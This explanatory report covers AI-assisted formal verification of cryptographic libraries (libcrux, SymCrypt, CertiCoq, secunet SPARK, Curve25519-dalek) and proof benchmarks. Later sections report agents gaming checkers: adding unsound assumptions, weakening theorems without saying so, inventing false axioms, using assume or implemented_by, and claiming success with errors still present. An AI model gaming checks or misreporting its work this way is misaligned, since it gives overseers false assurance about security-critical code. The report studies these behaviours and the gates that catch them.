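Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, led to a public dispute. It combines HACL* code with new routines in Rust, many of them for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. These include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) objected to Cryspen's marketing of libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), from the same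 firm, reports thirteen flaws in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. The table lists these flaws with the earlier ones from HACL*.

| Library | Flaw | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Two errors in the definition of correct behaviour | Specification |
| HACL* | Wrong byte order on some processors | Unproved C code |
| libcrux | Wrong results from the substitute for a processor instruction | Unproved code |
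| libcrux | Inconsistent byte order, which caused decryption failures in Signal | Unproved code |
| libcrux | A key-preparation step performed twice | Unproved wrapper around HACL* code |
| libcrux | A crash on a malformed encrypted message | Unproved code |
| libcrux | No standard protection against altered copies of valid signatures | Unproved code |
| libcrux | Two departures from the standard when checking ML-DSA signatures | Unproved code |
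| hpke-rs | No check for an all-zero shared secret | Unproved code |
| hpke-rs | A message counter that wraps to zero | Unproved code |
| libcrux | Wrong rounding in ML-KEM | Specification |
| libcrux | A missing step in ML-KEM encryption | Specification |
| libcrux | A false bound on values in ML-KEM | Proof |
| libcrux | A wrong description of a multiplication instruction for ML-DSA | Specification, accepted as an axiom |

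One of the most dangerous flaws was in hpke-rs, which uses a 32-bit counter to generate nonces, numbers that must never repeat under the same key. In release builds, the counter returns to zero after 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, and the nonces repeat. With the common cipher AES-GCM, a repeated nonce lets an attacker forge messages. Trying to prove that the counter never overflows would have exposed the problem, but nobody had formally verified that code.

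Cryspen replied on 12 February that not all of libcrux was verified and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) presented the three ML-KEM errors in the table.

The rounding error was in how the specification decompressed numbers. ML-KEM compresses a number to d bits and later converts it back by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest integer. To round, a program adds half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and is the right number for compression. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0. The Rust code used the right number, so users got correct results. The specification also omitted a step in encryption, which the Rust code performed correctly. The third error was in a lemma, an intermediate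 claim within a proof, which stated that 12-bit values fit into a single bit.

These errors survived because nobody had run the relevant proofs. The build system admitted the modules, so F* accepted their claims unchecked, but Cryspen's documentation still marked them as verified. Cryspen writes that every change must pass verification before developers merge it, but Symbolic Software found that no automated run in the repository ever turned on the checks for modules classed as slow.

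In these cases the code computed the right function, so an attempt to prove that it matched the wrong specification would have failed and revealed the error. Symbolic Software argues instead that complete proofs would only have tied the code to the wrong definition. The three ML-KEM errors are strong evidence against Cryspen's documentation and process, but in none of them did a checker accept a false proof.

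The ML-DSA error is more troubling for verification itself because it lay in an axiom about a processor instruction. Even running every proof might not have exposed it. Someone had to compare the axiom with what the instruction does.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but other records support parts of the criticism. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) lists the duplicated key step and the crash among flaws fixed in new releases. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen issued its own advisories in March with the severity ratings he had proposed. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and says the practices that matter are clear documentation and automatic proof runs.

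### Proofs for Microsoft's Rust code, written by AI agents

HACL*'s developers wrote new code in a language designed for proof. Product engineers are often wary of code generated this way because they have to maintain it. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) instead started from Rust code in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, and had AI agents write the proofs in Lean. Several of the researchers had worked on Everest.

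The tool Charon extracts the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates it into Lean. Rust's ownership rules prevent two parts of a program from changing the same value at once, so Aeneas can replace each change to memory with a function that returns a new value. This removes most reasoning about pointers from the proof. The translated function returns either a result or a failure, so a proof that it always returns a result also shows that the Rust code never panics.

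One small function in ML-KEM, for example, computes the remainder of x divided by 3,329 without a slow division. It multiplies x by 1,290,168, which is 2³² / 3,329 rounded up, and discards the lowest 32 bits. For any x below 6,658, this gives a quotient of 0 or 1. At x = 3,328 the product is just under 2³², so the quotient is 0. At x = 3,329 it is just over, so the quotient is 1. The function then subtracts the quotient times 3,329 from x. Automation in Lean handles the whole correctness proof, which shows that the multiplications do not overflow, that the subtraction does not go below zero and that the answer is the remainder.

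The whole development has about 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. Aeneas generated about 30,000 of the Lean lines, and the agents wrote the proofs, which make up about 125,000. The Rust code implements SHA-3, ML-KEM, AES-GCM, ML-DSA and several other algorithms. At least 7,400 lines of the Rust are experimental and not part of the distributed SymCrypt, and nearly 2,000 are models of processor instructions that exist only for verification.

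The proofs establish memory safety, freedom from panics and functional correctness, but not secret independence, which HACL* guaranteed in 2017. SymCrypt's developers instead write the code in a branch-free style and test the compiled programs for leaks.

Verification revealed several errors. In one case, SHAKE, a hash function with output of any length, returned some wrong bytes when a program requested the output in pieces of certain sizes. An agent could not complete the proof for that case, so it drafted a bug report and a one-line fix. The SymCrypt team had also found this bug by comparing implementations.

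Another error was in a comparison written to avoid branches, part of the code for the post-quantum method FrodoKEM. The code combines all differences between two arrays into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1 and shifts the result right to obtain a mask, but it shifted by 8 bits instead of 16. If the combined difference was 65,535, the code produced the mask for "equal" although the arrays differed. This comparison decides whether to reject an invalid encrypted message, so the error could make the output depend on a secret that the routine should have withheld. The theorem states that the mask is 255 for equal arrays and 0 for all others, so the faulty version could not be proved correct.

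Agents also proved facts that need more than calculation. In less than an hour, an agent formalized, in 1,400 lines, a published argument that a loop in ML-KEM always finishes. The loop fills an array by drawing 12-bit numbers from SHAKE's output and keeping those below 3,329, so it would run forever if too few qualified. SHAKE's internal step permutes a finite set of states, so repeating it eventually leads back to the first state. That state contains zeros, which are acceptable numbers, so the array eventually fills.

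### What experts still designed and reviewed

Although Lean checked every proof, the agents tried to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the claims they had to prove. Ho and colleagues therefore barred them from changing specifications, axioms or code without human approval while working on proofs. People also reviewed the main theorem for each public function.

Agents helped translate the standards into Lean, but experts designed and reviewed the result. The core definitions and trusted axioms come to about 2,800 lines, just over 1% of the development. They follow the standards almost line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two directly. The team also ran the specifications on official test inputs. Such a test would probably have exposed the missing encryption step in libcrux's specification, because the omission gives a wrong result for virtually every input.

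The team also modeled processor instructions, 122 as ordinary Rust code and 11 as opaque operations with axioms in Lean. Experts compared the models with the manufacturers' manuals, and the team tested the Rust models against real processors. These checks directly guard against the kind of error that undermined libcrux's ML-DSA proofs.

Users also have to trust Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler and the descriptions of Rust's standard library. Lean's kernel does not check quite all of the logic, because some proofs rely on automated procedures that run as compiled code. Callers outside the verified code, including those in C, must meet the theorems' preconditions.

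The team estimates that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust. Heiser's figure for seL4 comes to about $800 per line of C. The comparison is loose, since a kernel is harder to verify and the newer estimate does not appear to include the experts' time. The speedup within the project may be more informative. At first, the team needed about six months to verify one central part of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalize, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, and humans then spent a few days reviewing the work.

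In May, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) reported on a smaller project in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They found that AI provers handled simple arithmetic and branching well, but that people still had to find loop invariants. In the SymCrypt project, agents wrote those too. The May report is based on only two completed theorems and some informal trials with different AI systems, so it cannot show how quickly AI became able to do more of the work. Ho and colleagues compared three models directly on seven proofs, each of which they expected to take a person hours. Only Claude Opus 5 completed all seven in single sessions, at 2.5 times lower cost than Opus 4.8.

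## Benchmarks: how often AI systems can write the proof

The SymCrypt team chose its own targets and supervised its agents closely, so its success is a poor guide to how often AI systems can write a proof in general. Benchmarks measure that rate on a fixed set of tasks, counting only the answers that a proof checker accepts.

The tasks differ in how much the system has to write. DafnyBench (2024) consists of 782 verified Dafny programs with the loop invariants and assertions deleted. The system has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each program again. Similar benchmarks for Verus include Verus-Bench, with 150 tasks, and VeruSAGE, with 849 tasks from real Rust projects. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with code and a specification, and the system has to add the proof. In Lean, where a proof is separate from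 the code, the equivalent task is to prove a theorem about a given program.

Other benchmarks provide only the specification, and the system writes both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", and *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 77 textbook algorithms. A few benchmarks also test whether a system can write the specification.

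The Dafny method below, modelled on an example by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
    requires n >= 0
    ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
    total := 0;
    var k := 0;
    while k < n
        invariant 0 <= k <= n                 // the model supplies this
        invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2    // and this
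    {
        k := k + 1;
        total := total + k;
    }
}
```

Without the two invariants, Dafny rejects the method even though the method is correct. The first ensures that k equals n when the loop stops. The second gives the value of `total` after k passes, and it remains true after another pass because k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. When k = n, the second invariant becomes the postcondition. Most tasks need far longer proofs. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines.

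### Proposing, checking and repairing

Most AI systems write proofs in a loop. Bursuc and colleagues gave the model a file with marked gaps, and the model returned text for each gap. A script searched the text for known ways around the checker, such as `sorry`, which leaves a Lean proof unfinished. It then inserted the text into the original file, so that the model could not change the specification, and ran the verifier. If either check failed, the model got the error messages and tried again, up to a limit of five attempts for most tasks.

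Breen and colleagues allow 20 attempts and give the model a running summary of lessons from earlier ones. A script checks that all the original preconditions and postconditions are still in the file. A second model then looks for tricks that the script would miss, such as a rewritten definition that makes a condition trivially true.

The error messages help a lot. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of a sample of 200 VeriContest problems when Xie and colleagues gave it ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5% when it could repair its proof up to ten times. Weaker models gained much less, and GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5% regardless of the number of attempts.

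A checked proof is equally reliable however many attempts it took, so the success rate after repairs matters more than the first-attempt rate to anyone who wants a certificate.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

On DafnyBench, the best model in June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the programs. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89%, and that at least one of the models they tested succeeded on nearly 97%. Breen and colleagues' system reached 92.7% in June 2026. They report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier system, but their comparison omits Opus 4.1's result. Including it would reduce the lead to about 3.5 points.

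Writing code and proof together was harder. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, nine models together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Some of these successes were easier than intended. In a sample of successful answers that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages.

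Scores in Lean then rose quickly. The early results in the table come from Bursuc and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues. The later ones come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, and, for CLEVER, from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026).

| Lean benchmark | Tasks | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 25.4% (2025, nine models combined) | 77.2% (August 2026, one model) |
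| CLEVER | 161 | 8.1% (2025, nine models combined) | 54.0% (2026, proofs only, for code already written) |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 14.3% (February 2026) | 48.1% (August 2026) |

By October, a prover described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had proved or refuted the statements in all 189 VERINA tasks. A refutation shows that the statement in the task is false, so no system could have proved it. Zhao and colleagues mention that the company Harmonic found specification errors in 10% of VERINA, so errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the earlier failures.

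Scores rose most on VeriContest. In May 2026, the best model wrote a valid Verus proof for 13.8% of the problems at the first attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems in a slightly different version of the benchmark. The researchers' firm, Asymptotic, translates Rust into Lean with modified versions of Charon and Aeneas, much as the SymCrypt team did. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours. The agents could run Lean as often as they liked between official checks, and 71% of the proofs passed the first official check.

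One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program keeps the digits still to be processed in `cur` and the reversed digits in `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). Opus 5.5 came up with the invariant that continuing from the current pair always leads to the expected answer, here 321. The whole proof took it about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

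Serbanuta and colleagues also reran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 49 of them, with up to ten attempts at each. GPT-5.5 had proved 48.5% of an ordinary sample under similar rules, so much of the progress came from better models rather than the switch to Lean. However, Opus 5.5 may have seen the Verus proofs in training, since they had been public since May, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

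The median Lean proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried every theorem first, brought the average cost down to about $0.48. Kleppmann's *Prediction*, published in December 2025, had forecast that AI would make proofs cheap enough for formal verification to become mainstream. Until then, bugs in most software had cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. The predicted fall in cost came within a year for short programs with a ready-made specification. The dollar figures exclude the work of writing and reviewing the specifications, most of which the benchmark's makers had already done.

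### Whether solver-backed languages are still easier

The 2025 vericoding benchmark had different tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so its results could not show whether Dafny was really easier. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages. With 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

Dafny's solver fills in most small steps, so the model mainly has to write the invariants. In Lean the model has to write many of those steps itself, and it often used lemmas or commands that did not exist. Bursuc and colleagues add that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. Verus also has a solver, but its programs use Rust's fixed-width integers and ownership rules. The model has to rule out overflow and keep the types for specifications separate from those for running code, and many of its attempts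 did not parse.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to Lean, because Zhao and colleagues sometimes had to write specifications in a way that does not suit the language in order to keep them equivalent.

By August, Li and colleagues had reached 48.1% on the same algorithms in Lean, more than the best Dafny result from February. They used newer models, allowed up to $30 and three hours per task, and had the models plan the program and the proof together. To find the largest number in a list, for example, a recursive program can follow the same cases as its proof. A program that scans the list while storing the largest number so far is shorter, but its proof needs a lemma that covers every possible starting value. The models solved 3 to 8 percentage points more tasks when they planned the proof as well as the code than when they planned the code alone.

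The gap almost disappeared in the October results. Opus 5.5 proved nearly all of the 50 problems in Verus, and all 47 that also appear in the Lean set. But it had more tools and worked examples in Lean, so a gap could reappear on harder tasks under equal conditions.

### Tasks closer to real software

VeriContest excludes problems that a coding agent and a human expert could not verify within about 40 minutes. It also excludes problems that need floating-point numbers or complex data structures. Every remaining problem was therefore known to have a proof that is fairly easy to find, so a perfect score does not show that AI can prove arbitrary code correct.

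The prover that settled all of VERINA also shows this. Its developers automatically generated 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 translated Rust programs, and the prover proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000. Some of the rest may be false, since no expert had checked the specifications.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 108 open-source libraries. Each task requires several functions and proofs about how they work together, for example that looking up a setting returns the value last stored. Their best system, using Claude Opus 4.7, solved 22.2% of the tasks. The tasks are harder than contest problems because one missing proof makes the whole task fail, but they cover only a simplified Lean version of each library's core.

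A verified program can also be too slow to use. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified solutions to contest problems on the contest's own tests. 38 passed, and the other 89 exceeded the time or memory limits, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications fixed the result but not the running time, so the model could use a slow method that was easy to prove correct. In software that handles untrusted input, an attacker could exploit this to overload the system.

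### Proofs after refactoring

A certificate covers one exact version of the code, but programmers often reorganize code without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether existing proofs still work after such changes. They made small changes to VERINA programs, such as moving a function's body into a new helper function or swapping the two sides of an addition. Lean first had to prove that each new program gave the same output as the original for every input. They then ran the old proof on each of the 458 new programs that passed.

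Proofs by three specialized AI models still worked after 59% to 65% of the changes, compared with 48% for the human-written proofs that come with VERINA. Moving a function's body into a helper function broke the most proofs, leaving only 10% to 25% of the AI-written ones and 2% of the human-written ones working. Many proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its body. After the change, the body is just a call to the helper, so the next step no longer applies.

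Most of these failures were easy to fix. Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name in one place in 139 of the proofs, and this repaired 109 of them. They tested only short programs and small open models that could prove about one in seven VERINA tasks, so their results may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

A proof that breaks in this way creates work but doesn't give false assurance, as long as the maintainer reruns the checker after every change. The simplest repair may be to ask an AI system for a new proof, which costs about a dollar.

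When an update leaves behaviour the same, a maintainer can also keep the old proof and add a proof that C′ equals C on every input. If C meets the specification, C′ then meets it too. Mandiga and Li excluded this shortcut from their test, but their automatic search proved the equality for almost every change except swapped operands, where it succeeded in 41% of cases. The shortcut does not help when an update changes what the program does. As with seL4, such an update can require new invariants, and someone has to decide whether the specification should change as well.

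### A compiler proof by Claude Code

Two experience reports describe much larger projects than these benchmark tasks. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, February 2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, verified part of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. This part names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), let r = f(a), return r". Claude Code proved that if the original program finishes with a value, the translated program finishes with a matching one.

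Human experts had spent several months on a similar proof for a related part of the compiler, and Claude used that proof as a template. The new proof has 7,783 lines, 47% more than the old one, and took about 96 hours. The author gave directions, reviewed the work and, near the end, corrected two commands by hand, but did not record how long this took. Claude had earlier tried to complete an abandoned partial proof, but that attempt stalled.

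Claude also weakened a theorem without saying so. To cover programs that run forever, the template counts execution steps and requires the translated program to take at least as many as the original. This translation doesn't always meet that requirement. Under the compiler's counting rules, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the translation and two after it. Claude removed the requirement from the theorem and filled in zero for the number of steps. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid for the weaker statement, and the change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. Claude also produced the counterexample that explains the problem. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

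Paraskevopoulou also mentions an early report on F*, in which Swamy (2026) used language models to produce 10,000 lines of code and proof.

### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes a collection of security software at the German company secunet. AI agents wrote nearly all of the code and proofs in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language with a solver-backed verifier called GNATprove. The collection has 77,700 lines and includes post-quantum cryptography, the TLS and SSH protocols, and a chat client. GNATprove proved 49,280 conditions, of which 5,039 concern a data structure written by a human.

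The proofs for all the protocols and post-quantum methods show only that certain run-time errors cannot happen, including overflow, out-of-bounds access and the use of uninitialized data. This excludes several vulnerability classes. The hash functions, AES and the key-exchange method X25519 also have proofs of functional correctness.

Philipp estimates, from a single comparison, that the agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40 compared with verification by hand. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for the post-quantum method FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for comparable work. That is a factor of about 40, which falls to about 20 when the time for review and preparing the agents' instructions is included.

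The agents cheated here as well. When one could not prove some conditions, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents instead excluded large amounts of code from verification. He could not ban exclusions completely, because some code, such as code that uses network connections, has to stay outside SPARK. A human therefore had to review the exclusions.

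Some bugs remained even though every proof passed. FrodoKEM's encoding step always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version. Official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In SSH, an agent swapped two inputs when computing the encryption keys. The initial handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs didn't cover the order of the inputs because the specification didn't include it.

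## Curve25519-dalek: a Verus proof in 11 hours, after an earlier run that cheated

The reports on CertiCoq and secunet's SPARK code describe cheating by AI agents as a series of incidents. Sun and colleagues instead audited a whole library after an agent had reported success, counted the proofs that were not real, and rebuilt their system to reject such proofs.

The system, CryptoProver, runs the coding agent Claude Code in a loop with the verifier Verus. Its main target was Curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for calculations on the elliptic curve used in the key-exchange method Curve25519. Signal, Tor and many other security-critical applications use the library, according to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which runs a project to verify it by hand.

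### What people supplied and what the agent wrote

The library works with points on a curve whose coordinates are numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The code splits each number into five 64-bit words, much as HACL*'s Poly1305 code uses three. The operations on points use arithmetic on these numbers, and the functions that other programs call use the point operations. One of those functions, `compress`, turns a point in a format called Ristretto into 32 bytes.

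In the main experiment, people supplied four things:

- the executable code, which the agent could not change
- the contracts (preconditions and postconditions) of the public functions
- the definitions used in those contracts, such as what it means to encode a point correctly
- a trusted library with facts about the underlying arithmetic, Verus's standard library and 48 axioms

The agent had to write everything between the trusted library and the public contracts. For `compress`, it had to find intermediate facts about the encoding that would imply the contract, state each as a lemma, and prove them all.

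Because the contracts are fixed, an agent that weakens its own lemmas to make them easy to prove wastes its time but does not weaken the final claim. Suppose a public function must guarantee Q whenever P holds, and the agent writes a lemma that concludes B from A. To use the lemma, the agent must prove A where it calls the lemma, then use B to derive Q. The agent cannot call the lemma if A can never hold, and B does not help derive Q if it is trivially true.

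A lemma can also be strong enough to imply Q but false. Verus will not prove it, so the final claim is still safe unless the agent gets Verus to accept the lemma without proof. The argument also depends on checking the whole library, because Verus verifies each module against the other modules' contracts without checking their proofs. An early version of CryptoProver failed on both points.

### The first campaign

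The agent's task in the first campaign was easier. Sun and colleagues replaced every proof body in the library's human-written proof with `admit()`, which left 1,178 open obligations. They kept the lemmas' statements, so the agent only had to supply proofs. The agent was told not to change the specifications, add axioms or break other modules, but the system automatically enforced only the first rule.

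The campaign took 24 runs, 52.2 hours and $1,452, and the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's verification conditions. Sun and colleagues then audited the library by hand and found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had invented, and 5 more that passed in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere. In one half-hour run, the agent had closed three proof obligations by writing axioms into a neighbouring file and calling them.

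The eleven invented axioms were only about 1% of the obligations, but they covered important parts of the code. Six concerned Ristretto operations such as encoding and decoding points. Four concerned the Montgomery ladder (the routine that multiplies a point by a secret number) and related conversions. One covered a 27-step calculation of an inverse.

The most extreme one is about `compress`. In simplified notation, it reads:

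```rust
proof fn lemma_ristretto_compress_correct(point: Point, s_bytes: [u8; 32])
    ensures
        s_bytes == compressed_form(point),
{
    admit();
}
```

The axiom has no precondition, so under it any 32 bytes are the compressed form of any point. Given one point and two different byte strings, a and b, the axiom implies that both are the point's compressed form, so a = b, which is a contradiction. A proof that calls the axiom with the output of `compress` gets the postcondition immediately, and would do so even if `compress` always returned 32 zeros.

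A correct version needs a precondition that describes how the code calculates `s_bytes` from `point`. All eleven axioms lacked this link between output and input. Ten were false for some inputs, and the eleventh was true but unproven.

Sun and colleagues first asked the agent to prove the eleven axioms as they stood, and it proved none. In a fresh session, the same model then found and proved corrected versions of all eleven properties in 2.2 hours, for $45, so it had been able to do the work properly. Every invented axiom that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record, so they blame long sessions. The repair cannot confirm this explanation, because it changed both the session and the statements.

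The evidence is clearer for Sun and colleagues' lesson about instructions, that "rules without gates are only suggestions". The enforced rule held in all 451 rounds, while the agent broke both rules that existed only in the prompt.

### Eight checks on the agent's work

The rebuilt system ignores the agent's report of success. After each round, it runs Verus and eight mechanical checks, which Sun and colleagues call gates.

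| Check | It rejects a round if | False success it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Admit count | the number of open `admit()` statements has not fallen | Reporting progress without a new proof |
| Axiom drift | there is a new axiom | Proving a claim from an invented axiom |
| Specification drift | the specification under proof has changed by even one byte | Proving an easier claim |
| Sibling verification | Verus rejects the surrounding module or any file the agent edited | Breaking other proofs |
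| Tooling drift | the agent has edited the verifier's settings or the checking tools | Passing a doctored check |
| Git recovery | the agent has read source code from the version history | Copying the human proof |
| Frozen edit | the agent has edited a file outside its task, such as the trusted library | Changing the facts it may rely on |
| Forbidden construct | there are more `assume` statements or `external_body` markers than before | Having Verus accept a claim without proof |

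The `external_body` marker makes Verus accept a function's contract without checking its body. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) gives an example of the other forbidden construct, `assume`. A model had to prove that a function correctly tests whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. It put the desired conclusion into an `assume` statement after the loop instead of writing a loop invariant, and Verus accepted the proof.

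Some of the checks depend on one another. The axiom check detects only new names that begin with `axiom_`. The system counts an unproved lemma with any other new name as unfinished work. If the agent rewrites an existing axiom but keeps its name, the frozen-edit check catches the change. The axiom and specification checks compare the agent's files with a copy that the system made before the agent started and keeps out of its reach, so the agent cannot alter both.

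An attempt ends if the agent invents an axiom, uses a forbidden construct or edits a tool. If the agent makes a forbidden change to a specification, the system restores the original and lets the agent continue. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, and the system can start another one if progress stalls.

An agent can also escape a hard proof by reporting that the statement is false. CryptoProver accepts such a report only with a machine-checked counterexample. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from another Verus system that justifies this caution. An agent refused to prove that a protocol never has two leaders at once and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent, reviewing the work in a separate session, found that the specification did not allow even the first step. The first agent then proved the property, but it held only because a mistake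 in the specification prevented any leader from emerging in a cluster of two or more machines.

Each gate covers a trick that Sun and colleagues had seen or thought of, and they acknowledge that the gates do not rule out others. Tricks can also be disguised. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a file that imports `admit` under the name `shh`, and another that hides `assume(false)` inside a macro. A text search for calls to `admit()` would miss the first. They also run the proving agent, the reviewing agent and the checking scripts under separate user accounts, so that the proving agent cannot approve its own work.

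### False success in Lean and Rocq

Proof assistants can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which makes invented axioms easier to find than in Verus. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses these lists in a benchmark of 43 Lean projects. Its grader copies the agent's work into a clean version of the project, which undoes any changes to the specifications, then rejects every theorem that depends on an axiom outside a short approved list.

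The axiom list led to 368 rejections, usually because an agent had used `native_decide`, a Lean command that runs a claim as compiled code instead of having the kernel check a proof. Most were not attempts to deceive. One agent used the command to show that decoding reverses encoding for all 58 characters of the Base58 alphabet. The claim is true, but accepting this proof means trusting Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

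Another trick did not show up in the axiom list. In a task about finding the lowest-cost route through a network, an agent defined the function as "the cost that satisfies the specification, if one exists". This definition makes the correctness proof trivial but gives no way to calculate the answer. The agent then used a Lean attribute, `implemented_by`, to make the compiler run an ordinary route-finding algorithm instead. Lean had checked a valid proof about a function that never ran, so the algorithm the compiler used was unverified.

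The algorithm gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the trick. A stronger specification would not have helped either, because the function was defined as whatever satisfied the specification. Ye and colleagues now reject any implementation that uses this attribute.

Developers of Rocq agents have arrived at much the same defences. *RAIN* (2026) compares the theorem's statement before and after the agent's work, and rejects new axioms anywhere in the project. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) runs its audit in a separate process, so nothing the agent did to its own Rocq session can affect the result. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which covers both Rocq and Lean, also forbids additional imports because they can hide redefinitions.

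### The 11-hour run

With the gates in place, Sun and colleagues gave CryptoProver the harder task of writing both the lemmas and the proofs. It finished in 11.4 hours using Claude Fable 5, at a cost of $466.99. The whole library then passed all 2,031 checks in a fresh installation of Verus. The executable code was unchanged, no proof obligations remained open, and the only axioms were the 48 that people had supplied.

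The agent still made mistakes, including false lemmas. One lemma about Ristretto points held only for coordinates in the standard range from 0 to p − 1, but its precondition did not require that range. It failed for x = 0 and y = p + 1, where y is outside the range but equivalent to 1 modulo p. An early version of the rules froze the agent's own lemmas between rounds, which prevented it from correcting honest mistakes. A run under those rules stopped with 47 obligations open, at least two of them impossible to prove. Sun and colleagues then let the agent correct its own lemmas but kept the public contracts frozen.

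The agent first tried to prove the hardest lemma in one piece. It raised the solver's limit twice, but two checks in a row ran out of time. It then moved part of the calculation into a separate lemma and split two others, and Verus accepted the result. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the hardest part in the same way and also completed the whole task, which took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

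To find out what their system contributed, Sun and colleagues also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code without CryptoProver's loop, search tools or gates. After 7.4 hours and $1,117.17, the agent reported that it had finished, but the library still had five compiler errors and two verification errors. Its last completed checks covered only single modules, and it ended its session while a check of the whole library was still running. It also tried 38 times to look into the version history, but the sealed test environment prevented this. This was only one run, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

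A recipient who reran Verus on that library would have seen the errors at once. Rerunning Verus does not expose the first campaign's invented axioms, which makes them more dangerous.

The final proof relies on more assumptions than the 48 counted axioms. Some of the generated proofs call a lemma from the trusted library about shifting 128-bit numbers, whose body is `assume(false)`. A comment explains that the proof is waiting for a feature in Verus's standard library. People wrote this lemma, and the human proof uses it too. The forbidden-construct check did not flag it because the check counts only additions. The gates can show that an agent has not enlarged the trusted computing base, but a recipient still has to examine the original part.

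### Comparison with the human proof

The original developers report that three people spent five months verifying Curve25519-dalek. This can't be compared directly with the 11.4 hours, because five months is calendar time and nobody recorded the hours of work. The 11.4 hours began only after people had supplied the contracts, definitions, trusted library, division into tasks and order of work. They also exclude the time spent on building CryptoProver and on early setups that never finished the task.

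The agent also had some indirect help. Code it could not change called the missing lemmas by name, which showed it many of the lemmas it needed and helped it decide where to start. The files also contained about 5,800 lines of comments from the human version, three of which described proof strategies. The human proof was public, so the model may have seen parts of it in training, even though the agent could not look it up.

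However, the agent's proof does not look like a copy of the human one. The agent wrote 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the human version, and used about half as many lines. Only 88 of its functions have the same name and file as a human one, and the agent had to use some of those names because existing calls referred to them.

A separate run gives some idea of how much the trusted library helped. Opus 4.8 received the statement of every lemma, including those in the trusted library, but no proofs. It proved 1,430 of 1,433 obligations for $748.02. The human version had left eight obligations open, and the agent proved five of them. The model could therefore write most of the library's proofs itself, but people had still decided which facts to state.

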